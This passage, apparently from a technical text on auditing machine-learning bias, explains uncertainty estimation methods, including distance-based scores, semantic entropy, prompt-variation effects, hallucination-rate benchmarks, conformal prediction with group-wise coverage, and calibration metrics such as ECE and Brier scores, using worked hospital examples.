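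Some designs use information beyond the labels to determine the evidence. Prior networks also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, for which the correct output is low evidence. How well they work depends on how closely those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. Posterior networks don't need such examples because they estimate the density of the training data in each region and reduce the evidence where the data are sparse.

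### Distance from the training data

Other methods directly measure how far a new input is from the training examples. They compare features, which are the numbers the network computes in its last layers before the final scores. Comparing raw pixels would help little, because two photographs of the same eye can differ in almost every pixel.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, learns a central point e_c for each class and scores an input with features f(x) by its distance from that point:

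K_c(x) = exp(−‖f(x) − e_c‖² / (2s²))

where s sets the scale. With s = 1, an input at distance 1 from the centre scores 0.61, and one at distance 3 scores 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to 1, so an image of a squashed bug can score close to zero for all ten digits.

However, distances between features can miss an unusual input, because a classifier needs to keep only the differences that separate its classes and may discard the rest. A network that separates healthy from diseased retinas might give a blurred photograph of something else the same features as a healthy retina, so the photograph's distance from the healthy examples would be zero. DUQ counters this with a training penalty that keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input.

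The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps keep distant inputs apart in the features. It replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* rates SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods and reports that it matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than one prediction takes.

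Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. Low density at a new input indicates epistemic uncertainty, and high entropy in the softmax output indicates aleatoric uncertainty. An ambiguous scan from the hospital's usual machine would have high density and high entropy. A scan from a new type of machine should have low density regardless of its entropy.

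Postels and colleagues found that the reliability of such estimates depends on the network's design and training, so a good result for one network doesn't carry over to another. Most of these methods also require special training. An auditor with a finished network can still measure distances, but only in the features the network already has.

Distance from the training data can help find bias because it can flag patients from a group that was rare in that data, even if nobody recorded who belongs to the group. But a patient far from the training data can still be easy to diagnose, and being close to it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. If doctors had missed the disease in most of the women in the training data, a new woman with the same signs would be close to many examples with the wrong label.

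### A second model that predicts errors

An auditor with labelled examples can also train a second model to predict where the first one fails. The auditor runs the first model on held-out data and records whether each answer was right or, in regression, how large the error was. The second model learns to predict these results from the input, the first model's features, or both. The data must be held out because a large network can be nearly perfect on its training data, leaving almost no errors to learn from.

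In the hospital example, the first model makes 700 errors on the 10,000 test patients, including 250 in group B. If the second model is given each patient's group, even a very simple one will learn error rates of 5% for group A and 25% for group B. Otherwise, it has to find the pattern through other features that differ between the groups, and 250 errors may be too few for that.

A second model trained on a record of the first model's errors can catch mistakes that all the members of an ensemble share, because those mistakes still appear in the record. But it cannot learn about errors that are also in the labels, such as missed diagnoses of a disease that doctors regularly overlook in one group. Because the second model is also trained, it may fail when the patients change.

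Developers of language models use the same idea. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained "verifiers" to judge whether a model's solution to a math word problem was correct.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model is a classifier for the next token, so softmax gives a probability for each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer) = p(t_1) × p(t_2 | t_1) × … × p(t_n | t_1, …, t_(n−1))

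The total probability a language model assigns to an answer tends to fall as the answer gets longer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a total probability of only 36%, even if every word is true. Developers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities to correct for length. Wording also affects the total, because the probability of one answer is split between phrasings such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the answer can be a single token.

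Leading models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends by choosing option B, the probability of "B" as the next token will be close to 1, even if the earlier steps were doubtful. That probability measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning, not how likely the answer is to be true.

Not every company releases these probabilities. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (Liu, Wang and He, 2025) reports that OpenAI supplied probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while some other providers gave only the probability of the token the model chose.

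A user can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. This requires no special access, but the stated confidence is more text from the same model, and answers given with 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time. An auditor can use these scores only after comparing them with the model's accuracy on questions similar to those in the audit.

The best-known research on both measures is now dated. Studies from 2021 and 2022 found that language models were generally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Studies from 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 was current, found that models trained further on human feedback were often overconfident. These findings show that training can damage calibration, but developers have since replaced those models several times, so the results are weak evidence about any model now in use.

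### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Asking several times and comparing the answers gives an estimate of uncertainty without using the model's weights or token probabilities. Because answers with the same meaning can be worded differently, Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect false statements by language models.

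The method puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, which another language model can judge. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The original version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but simple counts also work. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

| Answer | Times | Meaning |
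|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |

The answers have an entropy of 2.05 bits when treated as five different strings. When they are grouped by meaning, they split 80% to 20%, and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the model had named Canberra ten times in ten different wordings, the string entropy would have been 3.32 bits and the semantic entropy zero.

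The semantic entropy would also be zero if the model had answered "Sydney" all ten times, so the method misses any falsehood that a model repeats consistently. It can also flag correct answers as likely errors, for example if a model is asked to name any Australian city and names a different one each time.

### How the prompt changes the measured uncertainty

Liu and colleagues built a test from questions with more than one right answer. They showed a model an image with four descriptions, two true and two false, and asked it to choose one true description. They made 1,000 questions from each of two public image collections, VL_Checklist and CREPE, and tested two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2-VL.

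With the answer key, they could separate hesitation between true descriptions from confusion of true with false. Let P be the total probability of the two true descriptions. The epistemic entropy treats these two as one option:

H_epistemic = −P log P − Σ p_i log p_i, summed over the false descriptions

The aleatoric entropy measures how evenly the total probability of the two true descriptions, P, is divided between them. The total entropy is H_epistemic + P × H_aleatoric. If the two true descriptions have a probability of 40% each and the two false ones 10% each, the epistemic entropy is 0.92 bits, the aleatoric entropy is 1 bit and the total is 1.72 bits. An auditor without an answer key can compute only the total.

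The "bias" in this study is a shift in the model's probabilities caused by details of the prompt that do not change its meaning. Liu and colleagues varied six such details. Three concerned the text: the phrasing of the instructions, the order of the descriptions and the numbers that labelled them. The other three concerned the image, which they stretched, rotated by up to 45 degrees or covered with noise. They ran ten variations of each kind and tested whether the results separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. The scores below are the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a random right one, where guessing would give 0.5:

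| Estimate of uncertainty | Queries | VL_Checklist | CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 1 | 0.735 | 0.580 |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| Number of different answers, same prompt | 10 | 0.676 | 0.582 |
| Entropy, same prompt | 10 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
| Entropy, rephrased prompts | 10 | 0.778 | 0.644 |
| Entropy, all three text variations | 30 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| Entropy, all three image variations | 30 | 0.770 | 0.629 |

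Repeating the same prompt ten times hardly helped, and on VL_Checklist counting the different answers was worse than using the token probabilities from one query. Rephrasing the prompt across the same number of queries did help. Combining all three text variations raised the score by 6.3 points on VL_Checklist and 7.2 on CREPE over the entropy from one query. Even the best score on CREPE means that a wrong answer looked more uncertain than a right one only about two times in three.

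Liu and colleagues also tried a method that adds a possible answer to the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it. Earlier researchers had found that models copy more when they lack knowledge than when several answers are valid. The method needed 20 queries and scored only 0.678 and 0.597, partly because it gave many questions identical values.

Liu and colleagues then examined where the prompt distorted uncertainty most. For each question, they averaged the probabilities over the ten variations to get a nearly unbiased reference. They measured how far the entropy from the single standard prompt was from the reference's entropy, and fitted a straight line relating this difference to the model's confidence in the true descriptions.

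For GPT-4o, the distortion of epistemic entropy was larger at lower confidence for all six details and both image collections. The order of the descriptions had the strongest effect. On VL_Checklist, the distortion was about 0.3 units of entropy larger at 50% confidence than at 100%. The corresponding slope for aleatoric entropy was about a tenth as steep and not statistically significant. Qwen2-VL mostly followed the same pattern with smaller effects, but changes to the labels had the opposite effect.

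The single prompt underestimated epistemic entropy by more when the model's confidence was lower. This held for every detail in both models, although four of the twelve results for Qwen2-VL were not statistically significant. If a language model had learned less about illnesses in group B and was therefore less confident about them, an auditor who used one fixed prompt could underestimate the difference in uncertainty between the groups.

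Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. Averaging the sets of probabilities from different prompts gives at least as much entropy as the sets have on average, so a typical single prompt will look too certain next to the reference. When a model is almost 100% sure under every variation, there is little entropy to distort. The slopes are therefore weaker evidence about the models than they appear. The better separation of right and wrong answers does not have this problem, and it supports varying the prompt across repeated queries instead of repeating the same one.

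Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now measures this sensitivity directly with AA-Symmetry, a test in its Decision Index. The test checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, and whether it remains consistent when the question is negated.

### How often leading models guess

The simplest way for a language model to express uncertainty is to decline to answer. Most tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a guess can only help. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from Artificial Analysis that penalizes wrong guesses. It originally had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than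 being wrong. Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, rather than among all its answers. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gives 177 wrong answers and declines the other 123. Its hallucination rate is 177/300, or 59%, but only 20% of the answers it gave are wrong.

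In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, lists the lowest rate as 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

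Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest main score, 67, and answered 79% of all the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of them wrongly and that its hallucination rate was about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding). So although it has the most knowledge, it guessed about as readily as OpenAI's model.

A year earlier, the best main score among 36 models was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly, a hallucination rate of about 49%. Anthropic's best model now gives far fewer wrong answers, even though Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that had become too easy. But the improvement seems to come from answering more questions correctly, since the model's hallucination rate is still around half.

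Developers can change this share considerably between models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier set of questions. Because the questions then changed, the November figure can't show whether OpenAI's rate has risen since.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking, at 1%.

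A high hallucination rate does not prove that a model misjudges its own knowledge. The main score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model that is right with probability p gains 2p − 1 points on average by answering. Answering therefore raises its expected score whenever p is above 50%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gives them all. About 80 will be right and 20 wrong, and its hallucination rate will be 100% because it declined no questions. An auditor needs the model's confidence in each answer to check whether that confidence is accurate, and the hallucination rate does not include this information.

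## Prediction sets with a chosen error rate

The uncertainty estimates described so far can rank answers by how doubtful they are, but none comes with a known error rate. An ensemble disagreement of 0.5 bits, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular chance of error. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses held-out examples to convert any such estimate into a prediction set, a set or interval of possible answers that contains the true answer at a rate the developer chooses. The method needs no access to the weights, so an auditor can apply it to a purchased program that returns only probabilities.

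### From held-out examples to a threshold

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a network chooses among five diagnoses, and the hospital has 99 patients with known diagnoses whose records played no part in training. The procedure has three steps:

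1. Give each of the 99 patients a score that is high when the network did badly. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a probability of 70% gives a score of 0.30.
2. Sort the scores and use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q, where n is the number of held-out examples, α is the chosen error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score.
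3. For a new patient, compute the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were correct, and include every diagnosis with a score of at most q.

If q is 0.80, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 55%, 22%, 12%, 7% and 4% gets a set of two diagnoses, while a patient with 90% on one diagnosis gets a set of one. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) compares prediction sets to the differential diagnoses doctors already use, which list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

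In regression, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error among 99 predicted hospital stays is 3 days, every new patient, easy or hard to predict, gets an interval of 3 days on either side of the prediction. To vary the width, a developer can divide each error by an uncertainty estimate u(x), such as the spread of an ensemble, take the 90th smallest result as q, and use the interval f(x) ± q·u(x). With q = 1.5, a patient with u = 1 gets ±1.5 days and a patient with u = 4 gets ±6 days.

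Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested this scaling on networks that locate cars and other objects in driving images. They used a variance that the network had learned to predict. Compared with fixed widths, scaling reduced a combined penalty for wide intervals and missed answers by up to 39%. It did not reduce coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true answer.

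### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the new patient and the held-out patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Random draws from one unchanging population satisfy this condition.

If the 100 patients are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%. In that case it is no larger than q, the 90th smallest of the other 99, and the set includes the correct diagnosis. For any number of examples, provided no two scores are equal, the same reasoning gives

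1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This argument doesn't depend on how good the network is. If the scores were random noise, each of the five diagnoses would have about a 90% chance of entering the set, so the average set would contain 4.5 of them. The sets would still include the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time, but they would be useless to a doctor. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, therefore consider the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

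The 90% is also an average over all the groups of 99 patients the hospital might have held out. With any one group of 99, coverage over many future patients typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend holding out about 1,000 examples, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. The "true answer" here means the recorded label, which may be wrong.

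### What an average of 90% leaves open

The guarantee applies to average coverage across the whole population, so one group can have much lower coverage than another. Suppose group A makes up 90% of patients and has 92% coverage, while group B makes up 10% and has 72%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee, although the sets omit the correct diagnosis for 28% of group B. In a more extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B, and overall coverage is still 90%.

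The same problem can affect a rare disease. About 14% of the skin photographs that Lu and colleagues used show malignant conditions. Sets with 90% coverage could omit the correct diagnosis for nearly three quarters of the malignant images if they included it for all the others. To prevent this, a developer can set a separate threshold for each diagnosis. A new patient's set then includes melanoma if the score for melanoma is at most the threshold calculated from held-out patients who had melanoma.

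### A separate threshold for each group

*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposed equalized coverage, which requires the same coverage in every group the user wants to protect. The developer sorts the held-out examples by group and calculates a threshold for each group. The proof above then applies within each group. Researchers also call the procedure Mondrian conformal prediction.

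Romano and colleagues tested it on a survey of 15,656 Americans, using neural networks to predict how much medical care each person used. They compared white and non-white people, with a target of 90%:

| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Interval length, non-white | Interval length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width, one threshold | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Fixed width within each group, two thresholds | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
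| Adaptive width, one threshold | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Adaptive width, two thresholds | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

White people's use of care was harder to predict, so their coverage was too low when all intervals had the same width. Separate thresholds corrected this by widening their intervals and narrowing the others. The adaptive version used a network trained to predict a low and a high percentile of the outcome for each person. It brought coverage close to equal even with one threshold, although equal coverage was not guaranteed. The white group's intervals were still longer, so separate thresholds alone did not cause the difference in length.

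The lengths are on a logarithmic scale, so an interval of length 2.91 means that the upper end plus 1 is about 18 times the lower end plus 1. Intervals can have correct coverage and still leave a great deal of uncertainty about one person.

Equal coverage tends to give the harder group larger sets because, with the network and the score fixed, a group's coverage can rise only if its threshold rises and admits more answers. Suppose the hospital replaces its single threshold of 0.80 with 0.75 for group A and 0.95 for group B. Group A's sets now include diagnoses with a probability of at least 25%, and group B's include those with at least 5%. For the patient with probabilities of 55%, 22%, 12%, 7% and 4%, the set would contain one diagnosis in group A and four in group B.

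Researchers disagree about whether this is fair. Romano and colleagues argue that larger sets make a gap in the model's performance visible and may prompt the developer to collect more data or measure better features. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, would equalise average set size instead, because set size influences the decisions of people who use the sets more than coverage does. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, reduce differences in set size by clustering diagnoses of similar difficulty and using the same threshold for everybody within each cluster.

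Equal coverage makes an audit easier. Once every group has 90% coverage, the auditor can compare set sizes directly. If the developer has equalised set sizes instead, the auditor has to look for differences in coverage, which requires new labelled cases.

Separate thresholds also require enough held-out examples from every group. With 20 examples, a group's actual coverage typically differs from its average by about 6 percentage points. With eight or fewer, the formula for a 90% threshold gives a position past the end of the list, so the set must include every possible answer. The hospital must also know each new patient's group, and some laws prevent decision-makers from using that information.

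### Why no method can promise 90% for every patient

A patient would like the prediction set to have a 90% chance of containing the correct answer for someone with exactly their age, symptoms and test results. No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a proof by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman for inputs that vary continuously, as blood measurements do. If a method guarantees the chosen coverage at almost every such input, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals must have infinite average length.

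Practically no two patients have exactly the same measurements, so even with a million held-out patients, the hospital has none with the new patient's exact values. Without further assumptions, it cannot rule out that outcomes change abruptly at those values. Assuming that outcomes change smoothly would help, as would having few possible inputs, according to *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026). But the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the assumption.

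Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee: 90% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of the population, however the subgroup is defined. Sets with 99% coverage overall easily meet this guarantee. Even if all the missed answers were in one such subgroup, they would amount to 1% of the population and so to at most 10% of the subgroup. These sets are much larger than ordinary 90% sets, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can produce substantially shorter intervals on average.

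### Guarantees for chosen groups that overlap

An auditor can still get guarantees for a limited list of groups. Separate thresholds work only if each person belongs to one group, but a 70-year-old woman belongs to both "women" and "over 65". The auditor can calculate her prediction set under each group's threshold and use the largest, but that set can be much larger than necessary.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, instead fit a threshold that varies from person to person, by adding up one adjustment for each group to which the person belongs. For every group G on a list of m groups, their standard method guarantees

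1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) × P(G))

where P(G) is the group's share of the population. The last term shows the price of a long list. With 20 groups, 999 held-out examples and a group that makes up 5% of the population, it is 20 / (1,000 × 0.05) = 0.4. The upper limit is then above 100%, so nothing prevents the method from giving this group needlessly large sets. With 9,999 examples, the limit falls to 94%. A randomised version achieves exactly 90% in every group.

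*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on the label as well as the input, such as women who have the disease. This matters when missed diagnoses are the main concern, because good results for healthy women could otherwise hide them in the average for all women.

Coverage can be equal across the listed groups but still differ within them, for example between men and women in one occupation. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, reduce such gaps without retraining the network. Within each occupation, their method raises the scores of the sex with higher coverage, which shrinks its prediction sets, and lowers the scores of the other. The method still keeps the coverage guarantee for each sex as a whole. Gao and colleagues also proved a limit on how far any method can narrow the gaps while keeping group coverage equal.

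### When the new cases differ from the held-out ones

Researchers call conformal prediction "distribution-free" because its guarantee holds for data from any distribution, as long as the new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones. Some people take the term to mean that the guarantee also survives any distribution shift, but a shift usually breaks exchangeability.

Suppose the hospital in the example, with 92% coverage in group A and 72% in group B, opens a clinic where half the patients belong to group B. Average coverage there falls to 82%, although nothing has changed within either group. Separate thresholds would prevent this drop, because coverage would be 90% in both groups whatever their shares. They would not help if a new scanner changed the images within each group.

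Weighting can correct for a change in the mix of patients if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a network for MRI scans whose held-out data are half infants and half adults, while only 5% of real patients are infants. Each held-out infant gets a weight of 5/50 = 0.1 and each adult 95/50 = 1.9, and the threshold comes from the weighted scores. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a coverage guarantee for this kind of change in group proportions. The guarantee is again an average, so coverage can still differ between infants and adults.

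Uneven weights make the threshold less stable. With these weights, 1,000 held-out patients have an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², of about 550. In the general version of the method, the new patient also has a weight. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage, so the set has to include every diagnosis. This is reasonable for a patient unlike almost anyone in the held-out data. To use the method, the hospital has to know or estimate the weights.

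If a disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan, the weights must depend on the diagnosis instead of the input. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that other methods cover every shift up to a chosen size. If the relation between scans and diagnoses changes in an unknown way, weights based on the scans alone cannot correct the threshold, and the hospital needs new labelled cases.

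For gradual change, Angelopoulos and Bates give a lower limit on coverage:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃_i ε_i

Here w̃_i is held-out example i's share of the total weight, and ε_i measures how far the distribution behind that example is from today's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every ε_i is 0.05, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 80%. Giving recent examples more weight can reduce this loss, but nobody knows the ε_i exactly.

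Missing data can also break exchangeability. Suppose all the held-out patients had both an MRI and a PET scan, and a new patient has only the MRI. Moayedikia (2026) points out in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* that the standard threshold provides no guarantee for this patient, and proposes treating each combination of available scans as a group with its own threshold. Three types of scan already make seven combinations, and each needs its own held-out examples.

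### Reading the size of a set

If the sets are large on average, the network or the score separates the possible answers poorly. If one patient's set is unusually large, that case is harder for the network than most. A small set is weaker evidence that a case is safe, because the 90% guarantee does not apply separately to sets with one answer. If most of the missed diagnoses belong to patients with small sets, the patients who look safest have the least reliable predictions.

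In *ConformaDecompose*, Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) point out that an interval can be wide because the outcome is noisy, the model is poor, or the held-out examples are unlike the case being predicted. To test for the third cause, they gradually reduce the weight of dissimilar examples and measure how much the interval shrinks. They use the shorter intervals only for diagnosis, because these no longer have guaranteed coverage.

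Comparisons between groups can also mislead if the groups contain different kinds of cases. In this invented example, women have larger sets than men in both routine and emergency cases:

| Cases | Share of women | Share of men | Average set, women | Average set, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Emergency | 20% | 80% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

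Women's sets are smaller overall because most of their cases are routine. Gao and colleagues test for such reversals by reweighting both groups to a similar mix of cases and comparing set sizes again.

With separate thresholds for each group, set size can reveal an error that ensemble disagreement misses. Suppose that for 15% of patients in group B, every member of an ensemble is confident in the same wrong diagnosis and gives the correct one a probability of only 1%. Disagreement is low for these patients, but the held-out labels show the errors. Because the sets may miss the correct diagnosis for only 10% of patients, group B's threshold rises to 0.99, and its sets grow to include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1%.

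Using a single threshold for everyone could hide the same problem. If group B is a tenth of all patients, these errors affect only 1.5% of all patients, which is within the permitted 10%, so the sets can stay small. The hospital would see the warning only if it had recorded who belongs to group B and calculated a threshold for that group. Even then, the sets would be larger for most of group B, including patients the network had diagnosed correctly, so set size would not show which patients it had misdiagnosed.

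## Testing whether uncertainty estimates are accurate

Conformal prediction controls how often a prediction set misses the true answer, but the confidence scores behind the set can still be wrong. Before treating low confidence or high disagreement as evidence of bias, an auditor needs to test those numbers on labelled cases that were not used to train the network or adjust its confidence. Several measures exist for this, and most fail to detect some problem that another detects.

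### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The simplest check is a reliability diagram. The auditor sorts the test cases into bins by confidence and plots each bin's share of correct answers against its average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated network, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the network is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few cases.

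The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of cases n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 1,000 test patients fall into three bins:

| Average confidence | Patients | Right answers | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 70% | 10 | 2 |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
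| 96% | 500 | 90% | 6 | 3 |

The ECE is 5 percentage points, but the average confidence is 84% and the accuracy is 83%, so comparing only these two averages would show almost nothing wrong. The network is underconfident for patients with low-confidence predictions and overconfident for those with high-confidence predictions, and the two errors nearly cancel in the averages.

Errors can also cancel inside a bin, as they did for groups A and B when every answer had 93% confidence. If the auditor had put all 1,000 patients into one bin, the ECE would have been 1 point instead of 5. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this dependence on the bins as a major limitation that also makes the ECE sensitive to small test sets. When confidence is near 80%, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated network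 an ECE of about 10 points with 10 patients per bin, and about 1 point with 1,000 per bin.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated without using any information about the individual patient. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that always predicting the base rate achieves this. If 10% of patients have a disease, a program that gives every patient a 10% chance has an ECE of zero but is useless for diagnosis.

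### Scores that reward informative predictions

Proper scoring rules catch the base-rate program. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities. The two common ones are the Brier score and log loss. For a forecast p of a disease, with y = 1 if the patient has it and y = 0 otherwise, they are

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = average of −log(the probability given to what actually happened)

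Lower is better for both. We can compare the base-rate program with a network that makes predictions for 1,000 patients. It gives 100 of them an 80% chance of disease, and 80 of those have it. It gives the other 900 a 2.2% chance, and 20 of those have it.

| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for everybody | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Network | 0 | 0.036 | 0.146 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but the network's scores are less than half as high. The Brier score can be split into three parts that explain the difference:

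Brier score = variance of the outcome − resolution + calibration error

Resolution measures how far the outcome rates in the forecast groups are from the overall rate. In both rows, the variance is 0.090 and the calibration error is zero, so the whole improvement of 0.054 comes from resolution.

Log loss punishes extreme confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If a patient has the disease, lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.01% doubles the log loss from 4.6 to 9.2, but the Brier penalty only rises from 0.98 to almost 1. A few extreme mistakes can dominate the log loss, while the Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities, which matters for rare diseases. Neither score has a fixed pass mark, because a high score can come from unpredictable outcomes as well as from a poor network. Even the best possible forecaster of a fair coin gets a Brier score of 0.25.

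### Intervals and rankings

For regression, the auditor measures how often the intervals contain the true answer (their coverage) and also reports their width. An interval from 0 to 365 days would contain almost every hospital stay but would be useless for planning. The interval score combines coverage and width, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. If a patient stays 9 days, an interval of 2 to 8 days scores 6 + 20 × 1 = 26, while an interval of 1 to 11 days scores 10. Small test sets are a problem here too, because with only 50 patients, intervals whose true coverage is 90% will often appear to cover 86% or 94%.

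Physicists also check the pull distribution, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) includes among its diagnostics. A pull is a prediction's error divided by its predicted standard deviation. If the forecasts are right, the pulls have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard deviation of 2 means the typical error is twice as large as predicted. An average far from 0 means the errors tend to fall in one direction, which is a sign of systematic error that no measure of width alone would reveal.

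An auditor who plans to send doubtful cases to a doctor also needs to know whether wrong answers have higher uncertainty than right ones. The usual measure is the ranking score from the GPT-4o prompt tests, where guessing gives 0.5, but this score depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. A network that gave every right answer 99.9% confidence and every wrong answer 99.8% would get a perfect 1.0, even though it would be badly overconfident whenever it was wrong.

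Tests that withhold the most uncertain predictions and measure accuracy on the rest depend on the network's accuracy as well as on how well it ranks its predictions by uncertainty. A more accurate network can therefore score higher with less useful uncertainty estimates. Both kinds of test also count every mistake as equally serious. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) shows why this matters in a task with severity grades, where mutual information was nearly the same for errors that put a grade 3 case in grade 0 (0.024) as for those that put one in grade 2 (0.027).

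### Temperature scaling

If a network is consistently too confident or too cautious, temperature scaling is the usual first correction. It divides every score by one constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 normally give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. With T = 2, they give 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. The order of the three diagnoses does not change, so accuracy stays the same.

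Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this single constant was surprisingly effective. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, it reduced the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3. More flexible corrections often did worse because they fitted noise in the held-out data.

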